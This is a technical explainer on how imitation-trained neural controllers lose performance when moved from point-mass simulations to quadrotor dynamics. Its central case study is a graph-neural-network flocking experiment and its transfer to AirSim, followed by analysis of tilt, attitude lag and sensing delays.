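# Transferring a learned controller from point-mass to quadrotor dynamics: how model mismatch degrades imitation-trained policies

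## Learned controllers, point masses and quadrotors

A quadrotor is an aircraft with four fixed rotors that all push along the same axis of its body. A learned controller is a function, nearly always a neural network, that takes in measurements and outputs commands, and whose parameters come from training on data. Training on real aircraft is slow and expensive, so researchers train mostly in simulation. Some simplify the simulation by replacing the quadrotor with a point mass, which has a position and a velocity but no body, and accelerates in any direction as soon as it receives a command. The trained controller then has to fly an aircraft with different dynamics, and its performance may drop.

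### States, actions and the closed loop

The state of a vehicle is the set of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, determines its motion. For a point mass these are position and velocity. An action is the command at one instant, and a policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the dynamics, meaning the vehicle's law of motion, in a form that simplifies to

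$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k),$$

where $k$ counts time steps, $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $\pi$ the policy and $w$ a disturbance such as a gust of wind. When they turn to robustness they put errors in the model into $w$ as well. That is one way to think about flying the wrong vehicle: the controller faces a disturbance that never goes away and that depends on its own commands.

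Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop. Each action changes the next state, which determines the next action, so an error at one step alters the policy's input at the next. For many policies, this input, called the observation, contains less than the full state, for instance only a camera image or the velocities of nearby vehicles.

The control period $T_s$ is the time between one command and the next, during which the vehicle holds the same command. Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues used a period of 0.01 seconds for the main point-mass simulations in *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks* (2019). With a longer period, the vehicle flies further on a command computed from an older state.

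### Two models of a flying vehicle

The point mass, which control engineers also call a double integrator, has two equations:

$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = u.$$

Here $p$ is position, $v$ is velocity, a dot means rate of change over time, and $u$ is the commanded acceleration. Position changes by velocity and velocity changes by command. If the vehicle holds $u_k$ for one control period, the equations have an exact solution:

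$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k T_s + \tfrac{1}{2} u_k T_s^2, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k T_s.$$

Nothing in this model prevents a command of 5 m/s² to the left from following directly on one of 5 m/s² to the right.

A point mass also has no orientation, so the simulator has to assign one if the policy uses a camera. In the quadrotor simulator *DiffAero*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) align the vertical axis of an imaginary body with the thrust and point its nose towards a smoothed version of the velocity. They warn that this may work less well indoors or in clutter, where a real aircraft benefits from turning on the spot to look around.

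A quadrotor needs two more equations, because it has a body that rotates. With the vertical axis pointing up, the rigid-body model is

$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = -g\,e_z + c\,R\,e_z - R D R^{\top} v,$$

$$\dot R = R\,[\omega]_\times, \qquad J\dot\omega = \tau - \omega \times J\omega.$$

This is the most detailed of the models in DiffAero, apart from a sign convention and a different encoding of attitude. The second equation has three terms:

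- Gravity, $-g\,e_z$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $e_z$ is the unit vector pointing up.
- Thrust, $c\,R\,e_z$. The number $c$ is the total thrust of the four rotors divided by the mass. The matrix $R$ is the attitude, and it converts directions in the body's frame into directions in the world, so $R\,e_z$ is the direction in which the rotors push.
- Drag, $-R D R^{\top} v$. The factor $R^{\top} v$ is the velocity in the body's frame, and the matrix $D$ holds the drag coefficients along the body's axes.

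The last two equations describe rotation. The vector $\omega$ holds the body rates, the speeds of rotation about the three body axes, and $[\omega]_\times$ is the matrix that performs a cross product with $\omega$. The rotors produce the torque $\tau$, and the inertia matrix $J$ describes how strongly the body resists angular acceleration about each axis. The term $\omega \times J\omega$ is the gyroscopic effect of a body that is already turning.

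The rotors produce torque by running at different speeds. Speeding up the rotors on one side rolls or pitches the aircraft, and an imbalance between the clockwise and anticlockwise rotors turns it about its vertical axis. The four rotor speeds control only the total thrust and three torques, but the aircraft can move in six ways (three directions of travel and three of rotation), so it is underactuated.

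Thrust enters the velocity equation only through $R\,e_z$, so in still air the aircraft has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. To hold its height at a tilt of $\theta$, the aircraft needs $c\cos\theta = g$, which gives a sideways acceleration of $c\sin\theta = g\tan\theta$. An acceleration of 3 m/s² therefore requires a tilt of about 17 degrees. A torque changes the body rates, which change the attitude, then the velocity, and then the position. There are four integrations between command and position, compared with two for the point mass. The extra two cause attitude lag, the time the aircraft needs to reach the required tilt.

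Some models fall between these two. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) drop the torque equation and assume that the vehicle reaches any commanded body rate within one simulation step. The simulated vehicle still has to tilt, but it can start and stop rotating instantly.

### From a command to the rotors

A quadrotor's autopilot runs several controllers in a cascade, each setting the target for the one below it. *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation of the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, shows the usual arrangement. The position controller multiplies the position error by a constant to get a target velocity, and the velocity controller turns the velocity error into a target acceleration. The software then converts that acceleration into a thrust and an attitude. The length of the required thrust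 vector gives the total thrust, its direction gives the tilt, and a separate yaw target sets which way the nose points. The attitude controller turns the attitude error into target body rates, the rate controller turns the body-rate error into torque commands, and a final step distributes these among the rotors.

PX4 caps the thrust that results from the target acceleration, not the target acceleration itself, and gives priority to vertical thrust. With a maximum thrust of $T_{\max}$ and a vertical part of $T_z$, the horizontal part can be at most $\sqrt{T_{\max}^2 - T_z^2}$. PX4 also limits the tilt angle. If a policy commands a very large sideways acceleration, the quadrotor therefore accelerates less than commanded, whereas a point mass would deliver the full acceleration.

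A learned policy usually replaces the upper part of the cascade and leaves the tracking controller in place. A policy trained on a point mass outputs accelerations, which fit the middle of the cascade. Zhang and colleagues connected their policy there by converting its accelerations into attitude and thrust targets for PX4. Tan and colleagues' policy outputs total thrust and body rates, one level lower.

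### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions of an expert, which may be a person, a planner or a formula. One common reason to copy an existing controller is to reduce computing time. Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem over a planned stretch of future at every step. Schoellig and colleagues describe networks that copy it, which usually run much faster and take the same time on every call. Another common reason is that the expert needs information the vehicle won't have. In the flocking work of Tolstaya and colleagues, the expert is a short formula that computes each vehicle's acceleration from the positions and velocities of the whole flock. No vehicle in a real flock would have all of that information, so they trained a network to approximate the formula from what neighbours within radio range pass on.

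The training itself is ordinary regression. Given $n$ states $x_i$ and the expert's actions $\pi^*(x_i)$, the optimiser looks for network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average squared error,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| \pi_\theta(x_i) - \pi^*(x_i) \right\|^2 .$$

Behaviour cloning is imitation learning in which all the training states come from recordings of the expert. The regression loss measures error only at states the expert visited, but in use the policy's own actions determine which states come up. A small error takes the vehicle to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound. If a policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at the expert's states, and each step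 costs at most 1, then its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. Roughly, this is because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can raise the cost of every step that remains.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It assumes that the expert's action is available at any state, and it runs as follows:

1. Run the expert, record the states and its actions, and train a first policy on them.
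2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Find the expert's action at each of those states, whatever the policy did there.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones and train a new policy on the whole dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2 the expert may also take over at random, with a probability $\beta$ that shrinks each round, so that a poor early policy does not fill the dataset with useless states. The extra cost now grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error at states the learner itself visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. Otherwise $u$ can be as large as $T$, so the extra cost can grow as $T^2$ and the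 advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with DAgger in a kart-racing game where a badly steered kart falls off a floating track. With behaviour cloning, more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart never fell after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of about a thousand data points.

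Tolstaya and colleagues used DAgger for flocking, multiplying $\beta$ by 0.993 after each training trajectory but never letting it fall below 0.5. If $\beta$ started at 1, it reached 0.5 after about 100 of the 400 trajectories, and the expert chose about half the actions for the rest of training. The guarantee from Ross and colleagues requires the average of $\beta$ to fall to zero, so strictly it does not cover this schedule.

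Later work suggests that the regression loss is even less informative. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as accelerations are, a policy's error in use can exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even for some systems in which disturbances die out on their own, if the policy is smooth and deterministic and learns only from the expert's recordings. Sufficiently varied expert data removes the problem. The theorem covers worst cases, and the paper uses a test system designed to be hard, so the result does not predict how a typical quadrotor policy will perform.

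The loss can mislead in the other direction too. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies for simulated robot arms and found that success rates generally held up while the loss on held-out data kept rising. The policy with the lowest held-out loss did substantially worse than the final one. Plain squared error followed performance more closely than the loss they trained with, though still imperfectly. Their tasks involve handling objects, so the numbers do not carry over to flight, but it is probably still necessary to fly a policy in closed loop to find out how well it performs.

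### Why train on a point mass, and what can go wrong

The most obvious reason to train on point masses is speed. Tolstaya and colleagues also used AirSim, a drone simulator with realistic flight dynamics, but it runs in real time and gave them about a tenth as many training data points as their point-mass simulation. DAgger makes this worse because every round needs new flights.

Experts are also easier to write for point masses. The flocking formula outputs an acceleration, which is already the action for a point mass. An expert that commanded torques would have to compute a target tilt for each vehicle and the torques to reach it.

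The third reason applies to policies that learn by differentiating through the simulator, as those of Zhang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues do. Neither group copies an expert. They compute how a change in an action now alters the flight many steps later, which means multiplying together the derivatives of each state with respect to the one before. For the point mass above, that derivative is the same matrix at every step:

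$$\frac{\partial (p_{k+1}, v_{k+1})}{\partial (p_k, v_k)} = \begin{pmatrix} I & T_s I \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a quadrotor, the Jacobian of the dynamics changes with thrust, tilt and body rates, and the long product of Jacobians is harder to use. Zhang and colleagues compared their models on several flight tasks and found that policies learned faster and more stably on point masses than on the full quadrotor model. Regression on expert actions needs no derivatives of the simulator, so only the first two reasons for using a point mass apply to imitation learning.

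A policy trains on its source dynamics and later flies on its target dynamics, which may be another model or a real vehicle. The difference between the two is the model mismatch. Zero-shot transfer means using the policy on the target with no further training. Tan and colleagues transferred their policy this way from its simplified simulation to Gazebo, a standard robot simulator, running PX4, and then to a real quadrotor. They gave the policy the vehicle's state and the obstacles' positions, so the test involved mainly dynamics and hardly any perception.

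DAgger does not prepare an imitation-trained policy for zero-shot transfer from a point mass to a quadrotor. It collects the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, but only under the source dynamics. On a quadrotor the same commands lead to other states, including tilted ones that a point mass does not have. The expert's labels may also be wrong there, since an acceleration that suits a point mass, which can deliver it at once, may not suit a quadrotor, which has to tilt first. The loss from transfer therefore has to be measured. Tolstaya and colleagues did this with simulated flocks and found a clear loss for some of their networks and almost none for others.

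## The flocking experiment

Tolstaya and colleagues gave a group of simulated vehicles random starting velocities and looked for a controller that would bring them all to one common velocity, regularly spaced and without collisions. Nobody chooses the common velocity in advance, so the vehicles have to reach it using their own measurements and messages from vehicles within a fixed radius. The communication links change as the vehicles move, and a vehicle that flies out of range may never come back.

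### The expert and the neighbour-only controller

The expert is a formula that Herbert Tanner, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas published in 2003. In a flock of $N$ vehicles, vehicle $i$ gets the acceleration

$$u_i^* = -\sum_{j=1}^{N}(v_i - v_j) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_{p_i} U(\|p_{ij}\|), \qquad p_{ij} = p_i - p_j .$$

The first sum matches velocities: a vehicle that is faster than the others slows down. The second handles spacing through a potential $U$, a function of the distance $d$ between two vehicles. Each vehicle accelerates in the direction in which $U$ falls fastest. The potential is

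$$U(d) = \frac{1}{d^2} + \ln d^2 \quad \text{for } d \le \rho,$$

and constant beyond the cut-off distance $\rho$. Differentiating gives a push of $2/d^3 - 2/d$ away from the other vehicle, which is 12 m/s² at half a metre and zero at one metre.

Tolstaya and colleagues print a minus sign before the logarithm, which makes the vehicles repel each other at every distance and leaves no preferred spacing, although the paper describes one at 1 m. Transue and Wang (2025), in *Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, print a plus, which puts the minimum at exactly 1 m and is presumably what everyone meant. The sign matters less in the main experiments because $\rho$ was also 1 m. The attraction that the plus version produces beyond 1 m therefore never acts, and only velocity matching holds the flock together.

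The expert is also very aggressive. The first sum equals $-N(v_i - \bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the flock's average velocity, so the correction grows with the number of vehicles. With 100 vehicles and a control period of 0.01 s, the change in velocity over one step is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ times the deviation from the average. Ignoring the spacing term, a point mass under this expert reaches the average velocity in a single step, unless its command hits the limit of 100 m/s² along each axis, about ten times gravity. At that limit, a vehicle that starts 3 m/s off along one axis needs three steps, or 0.03 s.

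The comparison controller uses the same formula but sums only over vehicles within communication range. It needs no global information, so a real flock could run it. But a vehicle that leaves communication range drops out of the sums at once. If two vehicles 0.5 m apart separate at 3 m/s, they have less than 0.2 s to correct their velocities before the 1 m link breaks.

### What K adds

The learned controller falls between these two. It is a graph neural network, which processes data held at the nodes of a graph by passing it along the edges. Here the nodes are vehicles and the edges are communication links. Tolstaya and colleagues adapted one type, the aggregation graph neural network, to links that change over time.

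Each vehicle first condenses what it measures about its neighbours into six numbers, three sums with two components each:

$$x_i = \Big[\sum_{j}(v_i - v_j),\;\; \sum_{j}\frac{p_{ij}}{\|p_{ij}\|^4},\;\; \sum_{j}\frac{p_{ij}}{\|p_{ij}\|^2}\Big],$$

with $j$ running over the neighbours. These are the ingredients of the neighbour-only controller, which multiplies them by $-1$, $2$ and $-2$ and adds them up. The vehicle then combines what its neighbours held one step earlier, and repeats this level by level:

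$$y^{(0)}_{i,n} = x_{i,n}, \qquad y^{(k)}_{i,n} = \sum_{j} s_{ij}\, y^{(k-1)}_{j,\,n-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the time step and $s_{ij}$ is the weight of the link. The network's input is the list $y^{(0)}, \dots, y^{(K-1)}$, a total of $6K$ numbers. Computing it takes $K-1$ exchanges, so with $K=1$ the network has the same data as the neighbour-only controller. Each exchange reaches one link further and adds one control period of delay. Vehicles send sums rather than lists of other vehicles' states, so message size does not depend on the size of the flock.

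In a simple example, three vehicles, A, B and C, are in a row with 0.9 m between neighbours and a communication radius of 1 m. B is linked to A and C, which are out of each other's range. The example covers only velocity across the row and ignores spacing. Every link weight is 1, and velocities stay constant over the two steps. A and B are at rest and C moves at 3 m/s.

| Vehicle | Velocity | Own sum $y^{(0)}$ | After one exchange $y^{(1)}$ | Neighbour-only command | Expert's command |
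|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −6 |

A's own sum is zero because its only neighbour is also at rest, so the neighbour-only controller does not accelerate it. The expert would accelerate A because C is moving. After one exchange, A has B's sum of −3 from the previous step, which indicates that something beyond B is moving. The rule $-3y^{(0)} - y^{(1)}$ then gives A and C exactly the expert's commands.

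This rule gives B a command of 6, but the expert's is 3. Now suppose A is at rest while B and C both move at 3 m/s. A's two numbers are then −3 and 3, the same as B's in the table, but the expert's command for A is 6, so no function of these two numbers can be right in both cases. The other inputs help here because B has neighbours on opposite sides, so its position sums cancel, while A's do not. In a flock of 100 the ambiguities are much harder to resolve, and the network has to output the command that is best on average. With a second exchange ($K=3$), A would also receive the sum of C's old value and its own.

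### Training and results on point masses

A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons maps the list of $6K$ numbers to an acceleration. All vehicles use the same weights, so one trained network can run on a flock of any size.

For the main experiments, Tolstaya and colleagues simulated 100 point masses placed at random on a disc. They gave each a random velocity of up to 3 m/s along each axis, plus a random velocity common to the whole flock. They redrew any start in which a vehicle had fewer than two neighbours or two vehicles were less than 0.1 m apart. They used DAgger to collect 400 training trajectories of 200 steps, or two seconds of flight, each. This gave eight million pairs of a vehicle's input and the expert's command.

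They scored a controller by the variance of the flock's velocities, summed over the flight:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\| v_{j,n} - \bar v_n \big\|^2 .$$

A low score means that the vehicles matched velocities quickly and kept them matched. The score does not account for spacing or collisions, so two vehicles that collide while flying at the same velocity add nothing to it.

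The extra exchanges helped on point masses. Over 20 test trajectories flown by the learned controller alone, networks with $K=2$ to $K=4$ had about a tenth of the cost of the $K=1$ network. At a communication radius of 1 m, the shortest tested, $K=3$ and $K=4$ did much better than every other controller except the expert, while the neighbour-only controller let the flock scatter until it had no links left. At 4 m, the neighbour-only controller beat the networks. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest this is because the network's position sums include neighbours beyond the cut-off, where the expert's potential is flat.

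Transue and Wang later ran both controllers from starting conditions not in the network's training data. The flock's communication graph broke apart from step 27 on under the neighbour-only rule, while the learned controller kept it connected. The benefit of the exchanges on point masses is therefore fairly well established.

### The move to AirSim

Besides having different flight dynamics, AirSim has slower control and delayed observations. Tolstaya and colleagues describe the test in a short appendix, and nearly every numerical setting differs from the main experiment.

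| | Main point-mass experiment | AirSim test |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 100 | up to 50 |
| Time between commands | 0.01 s | 0.12 s on average, standard deviation 0.018 s |
| Communication radius | 1 m | 9 m |
| Starting positions | random on a disc | grid, about 4.8 m apart |
| Limit on commands, per axis | 100 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

They could not fix AirSim's control rate, so they measured the intervals and built a second point-mass model to match. This model draws the length of each step from a normal distribution with mean 0.12 s and variance $3\times10^{-4}$ s² (a standard deviation of about 0.017 s). The motion otherwise follows the point-mass equations.

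Two conversions connected the networks to the quadrotors. The potential's preferred spacing of 1 m is too tight for quadrotors, so they divided the network's inputs by 6 and multiplied its output by 6:

$$x_{n+1} = f\big(x_n,\; 6\,\pi(x_n/6)\big).$$

The preferred spacing becomes 6 m, and the 9 m radius corresponds to 1.5 m in the network's units. The other conversion turns an acceleration into a tilt. With yaw fixed, they set roll to $\phi = u_y/g$ and pitch to $\theta = -u_x/g$, an approximation that holds near hover. To stay in that range, they clipped commands to 3 m/s² along each axis, or about 17 degrees of tilt.

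The clipping probably affected the expert a great deal. If the expert used the plain sum from the formula, a flock of 50 gets a command of 50 m/s² per 1 m/s of deviation from the average. The command then stays at the limit until the vehicle is within 0.06 m/s of the average, and it can jump from one limit to the other between steps. A point mass follows that jump instantly, but a quadrotor has to rotate through about 35 degrees, and its acceleration differs from the command while it rotates.

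The flocking experiment tested eight networks in AirSim. Four were trained there, one for each $K$ from 1 to 4, and four were trained on the retuned point masses. The neighbour-only controller and the expert, flown on the same quadrotors, provided the upper and lower reference for the cost.

The costs of all eight networks fell between those of the two references. For $K=1$ and $K=2$, the training environment made little difference. With more exchanges, the AirSim-trained networks did better, and the one with $K=4$ was the best of the eight. Tolstaya and colleagues published the costs only as a plot, on an axis from 0 to 12, which shows which networks did better but not precisely by how much.

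### Why the gap grew with K

Tolstaya and colleagues believe that the point-mass-trained $K=4$ network "has overfit to the ideal dynamics", but no experiment in the paper tests this explanation. Tolstaya's later doctoral thesis, *Scalable Learning In Distributed Robot Teams* (2021), repeats the test and the explanation but adds no new experiment.

Overfitting here must mean that the network learned relationships that hold for point masses but fail for quadrotors. The usual meaning, that the network memorised its training examples, is unlikely to apply because a $K=4$ network with the layers used in the main experiments has only about 1,900 parameters, very few compared with the amount of data that a fast point-mass simulation can produce.

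The design of the experiment rules out one simple version of this. A network trained at 0.01 s and flown at 0.12 s would face a much slower loop than the one it had learned, and that alone could have ruined it. Since the second point-mass model matched AirSim's intervals in both mean and spread, the cause must lie elsewhere. Several differences remain:

- A quadrotor must tilt before it accelerates.
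- AirSim delays the observations, and the retuning covered only the time between commands.
- Tolstaya and colleagues do not say whether the retuned point masses also had the 3 m/s² limit. If they did not, the networks trained on them learned from far larger accelerations than the quadrotors could deliver.

The amount of training data is another difference, but it probably put the AirSim-trained networks at a disadvantage. AirSim produces data slowly, so these networks likely had less to learn from, yet they did at least as well.

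Wrong labels from the expert don't explain the performance loss well either, because the expert flew the AirSim quadrotors and had a lower cost than any network. Its commands were good enough, at least for matching velocities. That loss must come mostly from how the networks estimated those commands from partial and delayed information.

This suggests a more specific account than overfitting. Regression with a squared error drives a network towards the average of the expert's commands over all the situations that produce the same input:

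$$\pi_K(z) \approx \mathbb{E}\,[\,u^* \mid z\,].$$

That average depends on the dynamics, because the dynamics determine which situations produce a given input. For $K=1$ the input $z$ contains only current measurements. For $K=4$ it also contains sums that are one, two and three steps old, and in AirSim three steps take about 0.36 s. In that time a point mass at the 3 m/s² limit changes its velocity by about 1.1 m/s. A quadrotor's velocity changes less because it has to tilt first. A network trained on point masses would therefore make errors when inferring the present state from old data, and a network with more old data in its input would have more room for such errors.

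This explanation fits the absence of a gap at $K=1$. It fits $K=2$ less well, since that network already uses data 0.12 s old and the training source still made little difference. The explanation is an inference from the design, but it could be tested directly with little effort by training the $K=4$ network on point masses whose acceleration lags the command, then flying it in AirSim to see how much of the gap closes.

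Chance is hard to rule out because there was only one network for each combination of $K$ and training model, and the appendix doesn't give the number of AirSim flights per network. Gama, Li and colleagues (2020) give some idea of how much training runs vary in *Synthesizing Decentralized Controllers with Graph Neural Networks and Imitation Learning*. They repeated their flocking simulations on ten versions of the dataset, and for their two nonlinear kinds of network the standard deviation was between about 3% and 13% of the average cost. Those simulations used point masses, and quadrotor results may well vary more. Still, chance is a less likely explanation for a gap that opens at $K=3$ and persists at $K=4$ than for a single bad network.

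One failure did not depend on where a network had trained. In both AirSim and point-mass simulations, Tolstaya and colleagues saw small groups of vehicles that were moving too fast leave the flock. Vehicles within such a group flocked normally, but the group never rejoined the others. Once the group has matched its velocities, every velocity sum that its members compute is close to zero, as it would be in one intact flock, so the inputs don't show that other vehicles are missing. Tolstaya and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of a hard constraint on connectivity.

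The escapes also make the comparison noisier. A group that leaves adds to the velocity variance at every remaining step, so a few escapes can account for most of a network's average cost. If there were only a few AirSim flights, one unlucky start could have shifted a point on the plot noticeably.

### What later flocking papers tested

No later paper on imitation-trained flocking appears to have repeated the comparison. Most follow-up work kept using point masses and tested how well a network transfers to flocks of a different size.

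Gama, Tolstaya and colleagues trained on 50 point masses at a control period of 0.01 s and tested on up to 100. They call the point-mass model a simple proof of concept and refer readers to the 2019 paper for more involved examples. Their best design, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, had a cost of about 1.5 times the expert's, and this ratio held as the flock doubled. The number of exchanges hardly mattered. For the larger of their networks without memory, the cost was 1.60 times the expert's at $K=2$ and 1.63 times at $K=4$. Their communication radius was 2 m, twice that of the main 2019 experiments, so each vehicle already had more of the flock in direct range. The benefit of a large $K$ evidently depends on how sparse the links are, so the AirSim result may not extend to other flocks.

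The paper that looks most like a replication, *Scalable Perception-Action-Communication Loops with Convolutional and Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Gama and colleagues, 2021), tests the effect of perception rather than a change in dynamics. It replaced the measured positions and velocities with AirSim images from four cameras on each drone, but the drones still moved by the point-mass equations, with accelerations that change instantly. With three exchanges, a network given exact positions and velocities had 1.70 times the expert's cost, and one given images had 2.26 times. In the researchers' experience, flocks held together when this ratio was below about 3. These figures cannot be compared with the 2019 plot, although both papers use AirSim.

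In *Control and Coordination of Multi-Drone Systems Using Graph Neural Networks*, Khopkar (2021) instead trained drones in a physics-based simulator on artificially generated flocking motion. This moves the possible mismatch from the controller's training model to the demonstrations, since artificial flocks may move in ways a quadrotor cannot.

*Learning Decentralized Flocking Controllers with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to providing evidence from hardware. It extends the expert with terms for avoiding obstacles and following a virtual leader, and its network combines relayed data from distant vehicles with the recent history of direct neighbours. The network was trained in simulation on 20 robots with accelerations of up to 10 m/s² and a leader moving at 1 m/s. In 20 simulated trials, it completed every run without a collision. With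 50 robots it still completed every run, although its average error in copying the expert rose from 1.71 to 5.00, so copying error was a poor predictor of whether the flock would complete a run.

Chen and colleagues then flew the controller on groups of four, five and six Crazyflie drones, small quadrotors made for research, which passed an obstacle and formed a flock on the far side. So a controller of this family, trained in a simple simulation, can fly real quadrotors. However, they report no measurements from the flights and did not compare the controller with a network trained on a quadrotor model, so the size of any loss in performance is unknown. Six drones are also an easy case, because information reaches most of the group in two or three exchanges and the leader was slow.

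The long training time in a realistic simulator is a practical obstacle to repeating the 2019 comparison. Transue and Wang may have found a way to shorten it. They built the symmetry of the problem into the network, so that rotating the whole flock rotates the commands by the same angle, and reached comparable flocking on point masses with 70% less training data. If the saving held for quadrotors, it would cut AirSim's tenfold disadvantage in data to about threefold.

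Later work has continued to emphasize flock size. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) studies how drones reconnect after a swarm is damaged, and its imitation-trained network goes from 20 drones to as many as 500 without retraining. "Zero-shot" there refers to the number of drones, but the term can refer to other kinds of transfer elsewhere in this literature.

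## What a point mass leaves out, and how that unsettles the controller

The point-mass equations leave out the tilt a quadrotor needs to accelerate sideways, the lift it loses while tilted, the lag of its body and motors, measurement delay, the time between control updates, the thrust limit, and drag. Some of these cause errors of a few per cent that one line of arithmetic can correct. Lag and delay can do more damage, because they can make a controller that settles smoothly on a point mass oscillate on a quadrotor, with swings that grow until something limits them.

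### Tilt and lost lift

The conversion that Tolstaya and colleagues used in AirSim, $\theta = a/g$, is the small-angle version of the exact relation $a = g\tan\theta$ for an aircraft that holds its height. Here $a$ is the commanded acceleration and the tilt $\theta$ is in radians. The two formulas separate as the command grows:

| Command (m/s²) | Tilt from $a/g$ | Sideways acceleration if the aircraft holds its height | Sideways acceleration at hover thrust | Lift lost at hover thrust |
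|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 17.5° | 3.10 | 2.95 | 5% |
| 6 | 35.0° | 6.88 | 5.63 | 18% |
| 10 | 58.4° | 15.95 | 8.36 | 48% |

The error depends on the thrust. If the autopilot raises thrust to hold height, the aircraft accelerates 3% more than commanded at 3 m/s² and 60% more at 10 m/s². If thrust stays at its hover value, the sideways error is smaller but the aircraft sinks. With a 3 m/s² command and no correction, it would drop about 23 cm in one second. At the AirSim limit on both axes, the aircraft both rolls and pitches by 17.5 degrees and needs 10% more thrust than in hover to hold height.

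Both errors are easy to remove. PX4 avoids them by working from the whole thrust vector. Kamel, Burri and Siegwart (2016), in *Linear vs Nonlinear MPC for Trajectory Tracking*, kept the small-angle formula for the tilt but divided the thrust by $\cos\phi\cos\theta$, where $\phi$ is roll and $\theta$ is pitch, to restore the lost lift. At the accelerations allowed in AirSim, the geometry of tilting is therefore a minor source of mismatch, and the time it takes to tilt is a more serious one.

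### Attitude lag and motor lag

Let $u$ be the commanded sideways acceleration and $a$ the acceleration that the aircraft produces. The simplest model of attitude lag closes the gap between them at a rate proportional to its size:

$$T_a\,\dot a = u - a.$$

When the command changes suddenly, the aircraft has made 63% of the change after a time $T_a$ and 95% after $3T_a$. A point mass responds instantly, so its $T_a$ is 0.

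Kamel and colleagues fitted this kind of model to measurements of how their aircraft followed roll and pitch commands. For a 3.4 kg hexacopter, which has six rotors but tilts to move just as a quadrotor does, they found a lag of 0.19 s in roll and 0.17 s in pitch. At the slow end, *Dynamic System Identification, and Control for a cost effective open-source VTOL MAV* (2017) reports 0.47 s for the DJI M100, a commercial quadrotor. That figure probably overstates the lag, because the fit has a gain of about 1.6, which means the modelled aircraft settles at a tilt about 60% larger than the command. A second-order fit to the same aircraft has a gain close to 1.

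Part of the lag comes from the motors. Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, measured a motor time constant of 0.05 s on a 40 g research drone, and *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) uses 0.076 s in simulation. A measured attitude lag already includes the motors, since the aircraft tilts by changing its rotor speeds. Changing total thrust involves only the motors, so a quadrotor near hover responds faster vertically than sideways, whereas a point mass responds equally fast in every direction.

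The lag leaves a lasting error in velocity. If the command jumps from zero to $u$ and stays there, the aircraft ends up slower than the point mass by $u\,T_a$, even after the tilt is correct. With $u = 3$ m/s² and $T_a = 0.19$ s, the shortfall is 0.57 m/s. Over 0.36 s, the age of the oldest data that the $K=4$ network receives in AirSim, a point mass gains 1.1 m/s and an aircraft with this lag gains 0.6 m/s. AirSim's lag may differ, but a network that used point-mass motion to bring old data up to date would make an error of roughly 0.5 m/s.

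The control design in *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026) treats the gap between produced and commanded acceleration as a disturbance with a known upper bound. This is convenient for a proof, but the size of the gap depends on the policy's own commands and is largest just after they change. Some training simulators model the lag directly, including one of the point-mass models of Zhang and colleagues and the simulator in *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024), which also adds a fixed latency.

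### Old measurements and slow steps

In a point-mass simulation, the controller usually receives the exact state immediately. On a real aircraft the state arrives late, by an amount that depends on the sensors and the radio. Gräfe and colleagues approximated the combined effect of state estimation, filtering and communication with a motion-capture system as a fixed delay of 8 ms. Faessler, Franchi and Scaramuzza (2017), in *Differential Flatness of Quadrotor Dynamics Subject to Rotor Drag*, also flew under motion capture and compensated for an average delay of 32 ms in perception and control.

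Outdoors, the delays are much longer. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2014), in *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, flew ten quadcopters that located themselves by GPS and broadcast their positions by radio. Data took 0.4 ± 0.2 s to get from one aircraft's GPS receiver to another aircraft, with occasional outages of seconds. The measured velocity trailed the target velocity by about 1.5 s. The velocity controller caused only a small part of that lag, and the rest came from the aircraft's reaction time, the GPS rate of five readings a second, and limited acceleration.

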